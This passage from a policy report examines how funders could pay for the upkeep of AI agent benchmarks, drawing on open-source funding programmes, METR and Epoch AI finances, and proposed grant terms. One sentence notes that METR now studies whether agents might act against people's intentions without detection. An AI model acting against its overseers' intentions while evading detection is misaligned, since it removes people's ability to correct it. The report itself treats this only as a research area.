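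Lührsen and colleagues' independently funded study is based on 38 interviews, 18 of them with people from funded projects. Maintainers said the money paid for work that companies rarely sponsor, such as three months spent clearing old bug reports. Most found the paperwork reasonable, but the researchers note that people hoping for another contract have a reason to be polite about the funder.

### When the money stops

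Log4j's history suggests that attention fades quickly. Contributions surged after the 2021 crisis, tapered off, and rose again when the German fund paid for work in 2023 and 2024. Another project spent its whole contract on keeping its staff and then needed to find €300,000 a year from the end of 2024. One maintainer, however, expected new documentation to stay useful for years, as long as the team kept it updated.

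Germany's Prototype Fund is a closer parallel to benchmark grants because it pays people to build something new but not to maintain it afterwards. Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding*, report that the fund spread €12.3 million over 293 projects, an average of about €42,000 each. Around two-thirds finished a working prototype in time, and roughly 60% continued development after the funding ended. More than half struggled to get money for the next stage. If benchmark teams behave similarly, many will keep working after their grants end, but "continued development" could mean anything from full-time work to an occasional weekend.

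Small donations rarely cover the shortfall in maintenance funding. GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, lets users sponsor developers. *Who, What, Why and How* (2021) found that sponsorship slightly increased development activity in the short term, but that only 20.7% of maintainers were satisfied with the income. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) found that sponsored developers were more active than those who sought sponsors but found none. Active developers probably attract sponsors more easily, so this is weak evidence that sponsorship made them more active.

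None of these studies measures the effect of withdrawing funding by comparing projects that lost it with similar projects that kept it. That is the most important missing experiment for a funder deciding whether to stop after one grant.

### The European Commission pays for bugs

The European Union began its own programme, FOSSA, after the flaws in OpenSSL were found. In 2019 it tried paying outsiders to find security flaws, which was cheaper than paying maintainers. It funded 15 bounty programmes worth €17,000 to €90,000 each, according to BetaNews' *Europe to fund bug bounties for 15 open source programs* (2018).

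The European Commission's *EU-FOSSA Bug Bounties in Full Force* (2019) announced that hackers had sent in more than 300 reports in the first two months, an average of about 20 for each programme. But each report also adds work for whoever has to check it. If a project can repair six flaws a month and a bounty doubles its valid reports from five to ten, its backlog of known flaws grows by four a month.

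The Commission offered a 20% bonus to people who supplied a fix with their bug report, and it planned three events that year where developers could fix bugs together. A maintainer still had to review each fix, make sure it broke nothing else and release it. The Commission's announcement gives the number of reports but not the number of repairs, so it is unclear how many projects fell behind.

Osborne and colleagues conclude that bounties work in mature projects but can overwhelm under-maintained ones, and recommend combining security money with general maintenance funding. The German agency now takes a similar approach, paying one company to run bounties and others to audit code, write documentation and contribute code.

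### Science software and the organisations around it

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, started its Essential Open Source Software for Science programme in 2019. It announced the first grants as support for maintenance, growth and community work (Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, 2019). By 2024, the programme had made 193 grants totalling $51.8 million, according to its own review, *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*. The average grant was about $268,000.

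In the philanthropy's 2023 round, which closed in October, applicants could ask for $50,000 to $200,000 a year for two years. The upper limit would have paid for about two-fifths of a year's upkeep of Inspect Evals at its 2025 spending level. It is unclear whether the philanthropy will hold another round. It assessed the programme itself, so there is little independent evidence about how the tools fared afterwards.

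In 2022, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began its Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems programme (POSE), which paid for new organisations to manage open-source projects but explicitly excluded software development. The first phase funded planning, and the second funded setting up the organisation. In the forum thread *US NSF Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems*, someone involved in an earlier award complained that the programme offered no money for programming and asked teams to interview 100 users and other relevant people to find support from outside the NSF.

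That is only one person's account, but a project with one exhausted programmer may need a second programmer more than a governance plan. It is unclear how many of the new organisations found lasting income. NSF has since replaced POSE with a programme that puts more emphasis on security, according to Granted's *NSF Renamed Its Open-Source Program and Added One Word* (2026). NJIT's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)* lists a budget of $40 million for 40 to 60 awards, each capped at either $300,000 or $1.5 million.

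| Programme | Money | What it mainly pays for | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative | $5.4 million by May 2014 | Developers, audits, testing | Early accounts only |
| EU bug bounties, 2019 | €17,000 to €90,000 per programme | Finding flaws | The Commission's count of reports |
| Essential Open Source Software | $51.8 million by 2024 | Maintenance, growth, community | The funder's own review |
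| Sovereign Tech Fund | €37.3 million by May 2026 | Contracted maintenance and improvements | An estimate by an employee; independent interviews |
| PESOSE, successor to POSE | $40 million budgeted | Organisations and security | Too early; one participant's account of POSE |

### How benchmarks differ from ordinary software

An agent benchmark is partly ordinary software, but it differs from curl or OpenSSL in three ways that affect what a funder can learn from these programmes.

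Benchmarks lose value as models improve. A repair to curl may be useful for decades, whereas

value of a repair = value per month × months of useful life left

Cybench could distinguish between the best models for about 18 months. A correction in its third month would have been useful for 15 months, while one in its fifteenth month would have been useful for only three, and so worth a fifth as much. By contrast, open-source projects can often leave minor bugs unfixed for a year without losing much.

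Open-source maintainers can ask anyone for help, and funded projects told Lührsen and colleagues that paid work sometimes brought in volunteers. But some benchmark tasks have to stay secret, so their owners have to pay for almost all the labour, which a fund for open software would probably not cover.

Finally, checking a change to an agent benchmark can cost much more than checking a change to curl, whose developers can run automatic tests for next to nothing. Running one agent on all 175 tasks of TheAgentCompany cost more than $700 in 2025. A team that did this for ten changes a month would spend about $7,000. If funding increased accepted changes by 175%, as in the German estimate, the monthly bill would rise to more than $19,000. Many changes need only a partial run, but any that affect the shared environment may need a full one.

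### Pay for maintenance explicitly

Funders that don't ask for maintenance tend to get new features instead. Osborne and colleagues describe a €32 million French government grant to scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, that initially favoured innovation over maintenance but later helped with stability and maintenance too. Open Philanthropy's calls for benchmark proposals had a similar bias.

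A milestone contract like curl's would suit a benchmark with a known list of faults, such as the 82 or so bad tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the repairs could be clearly defined and priced. This kind of contract is less suited to unexpected breakages, and a two-year contract could outlast the benchmark's useful life.

The Commission's experience with bounties applies almost unchanged to benchmarks. The forum user who reported SWE-bench Pro's faults got no reply, so a bounty for reports would not have solved the problem. Cheap AI audits will also add to the reports that a maintainer has to check. A contract for benchmark repairs therefore has to pay for people to make them and for model runs to test them.

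### Fund governance as well as code

Projects that receive funding sometimes have to decide who is in charge. One team told Lührsen and colleagues that the German contract had exposed a long-standing problem with its structure. Another said that nobody in its community could manage governance and finances full-time, and that this work should be paid too.

This lesson probably matters more for benchmarks, because keeping tasks secret creates decisions that open projects don't face. Someone has to decide who may see the hidden tasks, when a correction is large enough to require rescoring old models, and when to retire the test. FrontierMath's worst controversy came from its contract with OpenAI, and more programming would not have prevented it.

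But POSE's model would be too elaborate for most single benchmarks. A team could spend a year planning an organisation and another setting it up, by which time the original tasks might be saturated. An organisation makes more sense for a collection of benchmarks, or for one that regularly gets new tasks. Seeking outside money is also riskier for a benchmark than for most software, because many of the richest users a team could interview are AI companies, which have an interest in the scores.

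### Find dependencies before they fail

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund judged 195 technologies worth funding in its first year and found about 100 of them through its own research, according to the fund's *Our first year*. An open call alone might have missed many of these, since overworked maintainers have little time to write applications. Even so, 142 projects applied in six months, asking for €95 million, more than eight times the fund's 2023 budget.

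European officials want to do this on a larger scale. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) proposes to track what share of the software on a list of critical dependencies gets help from a new maintenance scheme. OpenForum Europe had called for at least €350 million from the EU budget in an earlier study, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). GitHub helped pay for that study and the German agency advised on it, so neither was neutral. The agency is also piloting a European fund, and ran a survey until 30 November 2026 to find out which technologies people depend on.

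Such a list would be harder to make for benchmarks. Software packages declare which other packages they need, so software can count the dependents, as Domenech Burin did when she chose her comparison group. No equivalent record shows who relies on a benchmark. Company launch documents and government test reports reveal some users, but private testing leaves no public trace. Citations are also a poor guide, because a benchmark can be most famous just as it stops being informative. If officials took two years to survey users, agree on a list and sign contracts, some of the benchmarks on it would already be saturated.

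Maintenance funding suits the software that runs benchmarks better than the benchmarks themselves. Frameworks such as Inspect support many benchmarks and remain useful after any one of them saturates. A fault in a framework can distort dozens of scores, so these dependencies are easier to find and more valuable to protect.

### Avoid a single payer

Osborne and colleagues review research that found that, among the 1,000 most downloaded packages for two programming languages, those with more sources of funding tend to have better security practices. This is a correlation, and well-run projects may attract more funders. Having several funders can also have practical benefits. Scikit-learn's consortium of corporate sponsors paid for full-time maintainers and balanced the companies' influence. One German-funded project without such a consortium had hoped many companies would each pay about $500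 regularly, but found that "that's not how it works".

If a project has only one funder, and that funder has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, the project has a 30% chance of losing all its income. With three independent funders, each equally likely to leave, that chance falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%. Funders of AI benchmarks are less independent, because a change in political mood or in AI safety fashions could affect several at once. Even so, a second regular funder would have softened the cut that Inspect Evals faced in 2025.

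The more payers a benchmark has, the harder it is to keep its hidden tasks secret if they all have access. If ten payers can see the tasks and each has an independent 3% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of a leak that year is 26%. A team can avoid this risk by refusing access to all payers, but then the payers have to trust that the tasks are good. Companies whose models the benchmark ranks have a stronger reason to want access than other payers.

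Having more donors also doesn't lower the cost of running commercial models. A benchmark team with ten donors still has to pay the company that makes the model for each run, or accept free credits from it, and depends on that company to keep the model available.

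## Ways to pay for a benchmark after its first grant

Including money for upkeep in the first grant is the simplest way to avoid depending on a single payer later. A funder can also renew a contract, support the organisation that runs the benchmark, or leave the benchmark to a government institute. Users could share the cost, or the funder could plan from the start to retire the benchmark.

| Option | Who pays | What triggers payment | Risk to independence | How it fails |
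|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve in the first grant | The original funder | A date or a review | Low once the team has the money | The team spends it on building |
| Renewable contract | A foundation or public agency | Finished work, then a decision to renew | The buyer may control the tasks | Nobody renews it |
| Core funding | An organisation's donors | Regular instalments | High if one donor dominates | The organisation moves on to other work |
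| Government adoption | Taxpayers | The institute's budget | The institute's own needs come first | Budget cuts |
| Pool of users | Companies and other testers | Membership or access fees | Payers may have models in the ranking | Users wait for others to pay |
| Planned retirement | The original funder | Agreed signs that the test has stopped being useful | Low | People keep quoting old scores |

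### A reserve in the first grant

ForecastBench tests how well language models predict future events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges an Open Philanthropy grant to maintain and update the benchmark for three years. This is probably the $100,000 grant that the Forecasting Research Institute received under the 2023 call, although Open Philanthropy doesn't name the benchmark in its notice. The call didn't ask for upkeep, but a team could evidently get money for it.

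If it is the same grant, it comes to about $33,000 a year. The benchmark's design helps explain how the team could manage on so little. Every night a program collects questions from nine sources, such as prediction markets and a database of armed conflicts, and checks which events have happened. Every two weeks it draws 1,000 questions from a bank of almost 6,000. Many come from templates, such as whether the number of protests in a country will rise by at least 10% by a certain date, so new ones cost almost nothing to write.

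The automation still needs some maintenance. The nine sources have to stay available, and the program used a version of GPT-3.5 to sort the questions and discard bad ones, so someone has to find a substitute if OpenAI withdraws that model. Comparisons with people are also expensive to repeat. For the first comparison, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 expert forecasters to work on questions over nine days.

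Most agent benchmarks can't generate tasks this cheaply, so they would need a larger reserve. A team that falls behind schedule will also be tempted to spend the reserve on finishing the benchmark. The funder can prevent this by paying for upkeep in a separate instalment after release.

### Contracts that someone has to renew

ARIA's contract for its Arena, the British platform where agents interact, is renewable after the first year. ARIA may also pay its partner bonuses for usage, which would reward the partner for keeping the platform attractive but could discourage it from retiring a popular challenge that has become too easy. ARIA reduces this risk by choosing the challenges itself. It also plans a committee to give independent opinions on safety questions, including changes to a challenge's rules. A similar committee could rule on disputed corrections to an ordinary benchmark.

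Inspect Evals is the clearest example of government adoption. UK AISI helped launch the collection and then paid a contractor to maintain it. AISI had a practical reason to do so, as one of its engineers wrote in support of Arcadia Impact's 2025 funding bid that users' bug reports had helped guide the development of Inspect itself. But when AISI's budget was tight, Arcadia Impact had to look for money elsewhere.

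A government institute is more independent than an AI company because it doesn't sell models, but its contractors may still have ties to the industry. One engineer on Arcadia Impact's proposed team was also contracting for Anthropic.

### Core funding at METR and Epoch AI

METR can repair its tests without a new grant for each repair because donors support the whole organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous abilities. About $17 million of this was for METR's work.

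The tax filing summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR received $13.6 million in 2024, almost all of it in contributions, and spent $8.2 million. It ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million. If METR could spend all of that freely, it could have continued at the same rate for

5.4/8.2 × 12 ≈ 8 months

without any new income. A university team whose project grant has run out usually has no such cushion.

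METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies, so its running costs would rise if they withdrew it. Its named donors include several foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* presents this range of donors as protecting its independence. METR doesn't say how much each one gives, so outsiders can't tell how well it would cope with losing the largest.

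Epoch AI, which publishes more of these figures, depends heavily on one donor. It lists nine awards from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling $47.8 million. The listed donations from other donors with published amounts total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of this money. The percentage leaves out small donations, one award of undisclosed size from Schmidt Sciences, and Epoch AI's income from paid work.

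One of the nine awards was $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. The award came to little more than $200 for each of the benchmark's original 300 or so problems, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch AI still had to correct or remove 42% of the problems the following year.

Epoch AI also lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026, but it is unclear whether this was part of the review that led to the corrections. If it was, OpenAI helped pay to correct a benchmark in which it owns many of the problems. That is reasonable for an owner, but OpenAI's models are also in the ranking, so Epoch AI should explain who decided which problems to change. The ranking stayed similar after the corrections, so there is no sign that they favoured OpenAI.

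When Epoch AI considers paid work, it asks whether it would keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise companies. However, it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a financial interest in the industry it measures.

Neither organisation has to maintain a particular benchmark. METR used to concentrate on what agents can do, but now also studies whether they might act against people's intentions and whether anyone could detect it. That may be a better use of its money, but a donor who wants to keep one benchmark going would have to attach conditions to the donation.

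### Asking users to share the bill

After the dispute over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, Epoch AI promised to give AI companies equal access to its future benchmarks, for example by charging any company a fee. Such fees could pay for upkeep if enough companies bought access, but Epoch AI's set of unsolved problems still has only one customer, OpenAI. No agent benchmark appears to have a group of paying users, so the best precedent for this kind of funding is still the consortium behind scikit-learn.

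Each user of a benchmark would rather let the others pay for it. Suppose ten organisations each get $15,000 a year of value from a benchmark that costs $80,000 a year to maintain. If all ten split the cost equally, each would pay $8,000. But six of them could cover it for about $13,300 each and still benefit, so every organisation can hope to be one of the four that pay nothing. If only five are willing to pay, each share rises to $16,000, which is more than the benchmark is worth to them, and the shared funding ends.

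The organiser could ask organisations for $10,000 each and promise to collect no money until eight have signed up. Each one would then know that refusing might end the benchmark. Companies that contribute shouldn't choose the tasks, because their own models will be in the results.

### When a donor changes its priorities

Funders can change their plans quickly. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund invited proposals for AI tools that help people forecast and reason, and benchmarks were eligible. Coefficient Giving planned to award $8–10 million, usually $100,000 to $1 million per project. It stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer of the proposed projects than planned.

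This call was better suited to funding upkeep than either of the foundation's agent benchmark calls. For evaluations of AI reasoning, Coefficient Giving preferred teams that planned to add new models to their published results. It was also open to projects that only curated existing benchmarks and publicised their results. The closure therefore removed a possible source of money for work that other calls had not covered.

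The forecasting fund became inactive on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI. Open Philanthropy had already announced $10.08 million over three years for the institute behind ForecastBench in February 2025 (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). That money should last until about early 2028, when the institute may have to convince foundation staff whose main interest is AI rather than forecasting.

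There is no evidence that ForecastBench lost money because of the decision. But its upkeep grant and its institute's core funding came from the same foundation, so they were not independent sources of income. Epoch AI has the same problem on a larger scale, although its recent $22.7 million award makes it unlikely to run out of money soon.

### A budget for three years

A funder can compare these options with a simple budget:

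total cost = building + yearly upkeep × years of use + cost per refresh × number of refreshes

A refresh is a new set of tasks, usually harder ones. Suppose that building the benchmark costs $1 million, upkeep costs $80,000 a year for three years, and the team refreshes the tasks once for $250,000:

$1,000,000 + 3 × $80,000 + $250,000 = $1,490,000

These inputs are assumptions with some basis in real figures. The nineteen grants traced to the 2023 call averaged almost $1.1 million. At the pay rates in Arcadia Impact's bid, $80,000 would cover about half a year's pay for a full-time engineer, with nothing left for running models. The refresh money would buy about 147 tasks if each took 17 hours, as on TheAgentCompany, at $100 an hour. Harder tasks would take longer, so the same money would buy fewer.

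If the benchmark saturates after one year, the result depends on what the funder does next. In the last row of the table, the funder pays for the refresh and two more years of upkeep, but the new tasks also turn out to be too easy.

| What happens | Total cost | Useful life | Cost per useful month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark stays useful for three years, with one refresh | $1,490,000 | 36 months | $41,400 |
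| It saturates after one year and the funder stops | $1,080,000 | 12 months | $90,000 |
| It saturates after one year and the funder keeps paying | $1,490,000 | 12 months | $124,200 |

At the end of the first year, the funder has already spent $1,080,000 and can't get it back. The decision is only about the other $410,000. If the refresh adds m useful months, each of them costs

$250,000/m + $6,667

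where the second term is a month of upkeep. A new benchmark that also lasted one year would cost $90,000 per useful month, so the refresh is the better purchase if it adds more than three months. But if the new benchmark would last three years without a refresh, it would cost only $34,400 a month, and the refresh would have to add more than nine months.

The funder doesn't have to decide in advance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that continuing will be worthwhile after the first year. A review at that point would reduce the expected cost to

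$1,080,000 + 0.5 × $410,000 = $1,285,000

which is $205,000 less than an unconditional promise. The disadvantage is that the team would find it harder to hire a good maintainer, who might have a job for only a year. A few months' notice before the money stops would help, and would cost much less than the amount saved.

### When a new benchmark is the better purchase

Automatic upkeep funding can continue to pay for a benchmark after people have stopped needing it. If Open Philanthropy had promised all nineteen grants $80,000 a year for three years of upkeep, it would have committed $4.56 million, even though several of the teams have no confirmed public benchmark to maintain. The same money could build four new benchmarks at $1 million each and maintain each of them for a year.

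Keeping an outdated benchmark can also do harm. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues warn in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) that its scores can overstate models' capabilities, or hide them and help developers exaggerate the models' safety. They propose criteria for retiring a benchmark fully or in part. METR retired part of its suite in January 2026 by removing 15 tasks.

A maintainer whose salary depends on a benchmark is a poor judge of when to end it, so the funder and the team should agree on a rule beforehand. If the rule is to retire a benchmark when the best three systems are within the margin of error of each other, a benchmark with 20 tasks might meet it at launch because its margin is so wide. Waiting for a score of 90% doesn't always work either, because faulty tasks can keep scores obtained without cheating below that, as in SWE-bench Verified. The team should therefore check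 for faulty tasks before it applies the rule.

A retired benchmark should be kept in an archive, which can include the code, the software environment, the scores and the records of each run. Epoch AI still has a page, marked "old", for the first version of FrontierMath's hardest problems, though this was a replacement rather than a planned retirement. The team could also publish its hidden tasks, unless they would help attackers, so that outsiders could check the old scores.

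For saturated benchmarks that testers still use to check their setups, a place in a shared collection may be enough. Even if it cost several times the Inspect Evals average of £4,000 a year, it would be far cheaper than $80,000.

### Terms a funder could write into a grant

The grant agreement could include these terms:

- The team names a maintainer and a substitute, both with access to the code and any hidden tasks.
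- The funder holds back money for the first year of upkeep and pays it after release.
- The maintainer answers reports of faults within an agreed time. Inspect Evals aimed for three days.
- The team numbers every version, explains each correction, saves the records of its runs and rescores models that are still available.
- An outside reviewer checks each year whether the benchmark still separates the best systems, who uses it, and whether another refresh would cost less per useful month than a replacement.
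- The team tells the public who pays for the benchmark, who owns it and who can see the hidden tasks. This includes free model access and any money it accepts later.
- An open licence covers the code, and the funder can appoint a new maintainer if the team stops.
- The funder gives six months' notice before ending support, even if it closes the programme that made the grant.
- The agreement sets a rule for retirement and reserves enough money to archive the final version.

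Most of the terms that bind the team are easier to enforce while the funder still holds some of the money. Once it has paid the last instalment, a foundation is unlikely to sue a university over an unanswered bug report. The reserve therefore pays for the work and gives the team a reason to keep its promises. The notice period, which binds the funder, would help most if a foundation changed its priorities again.
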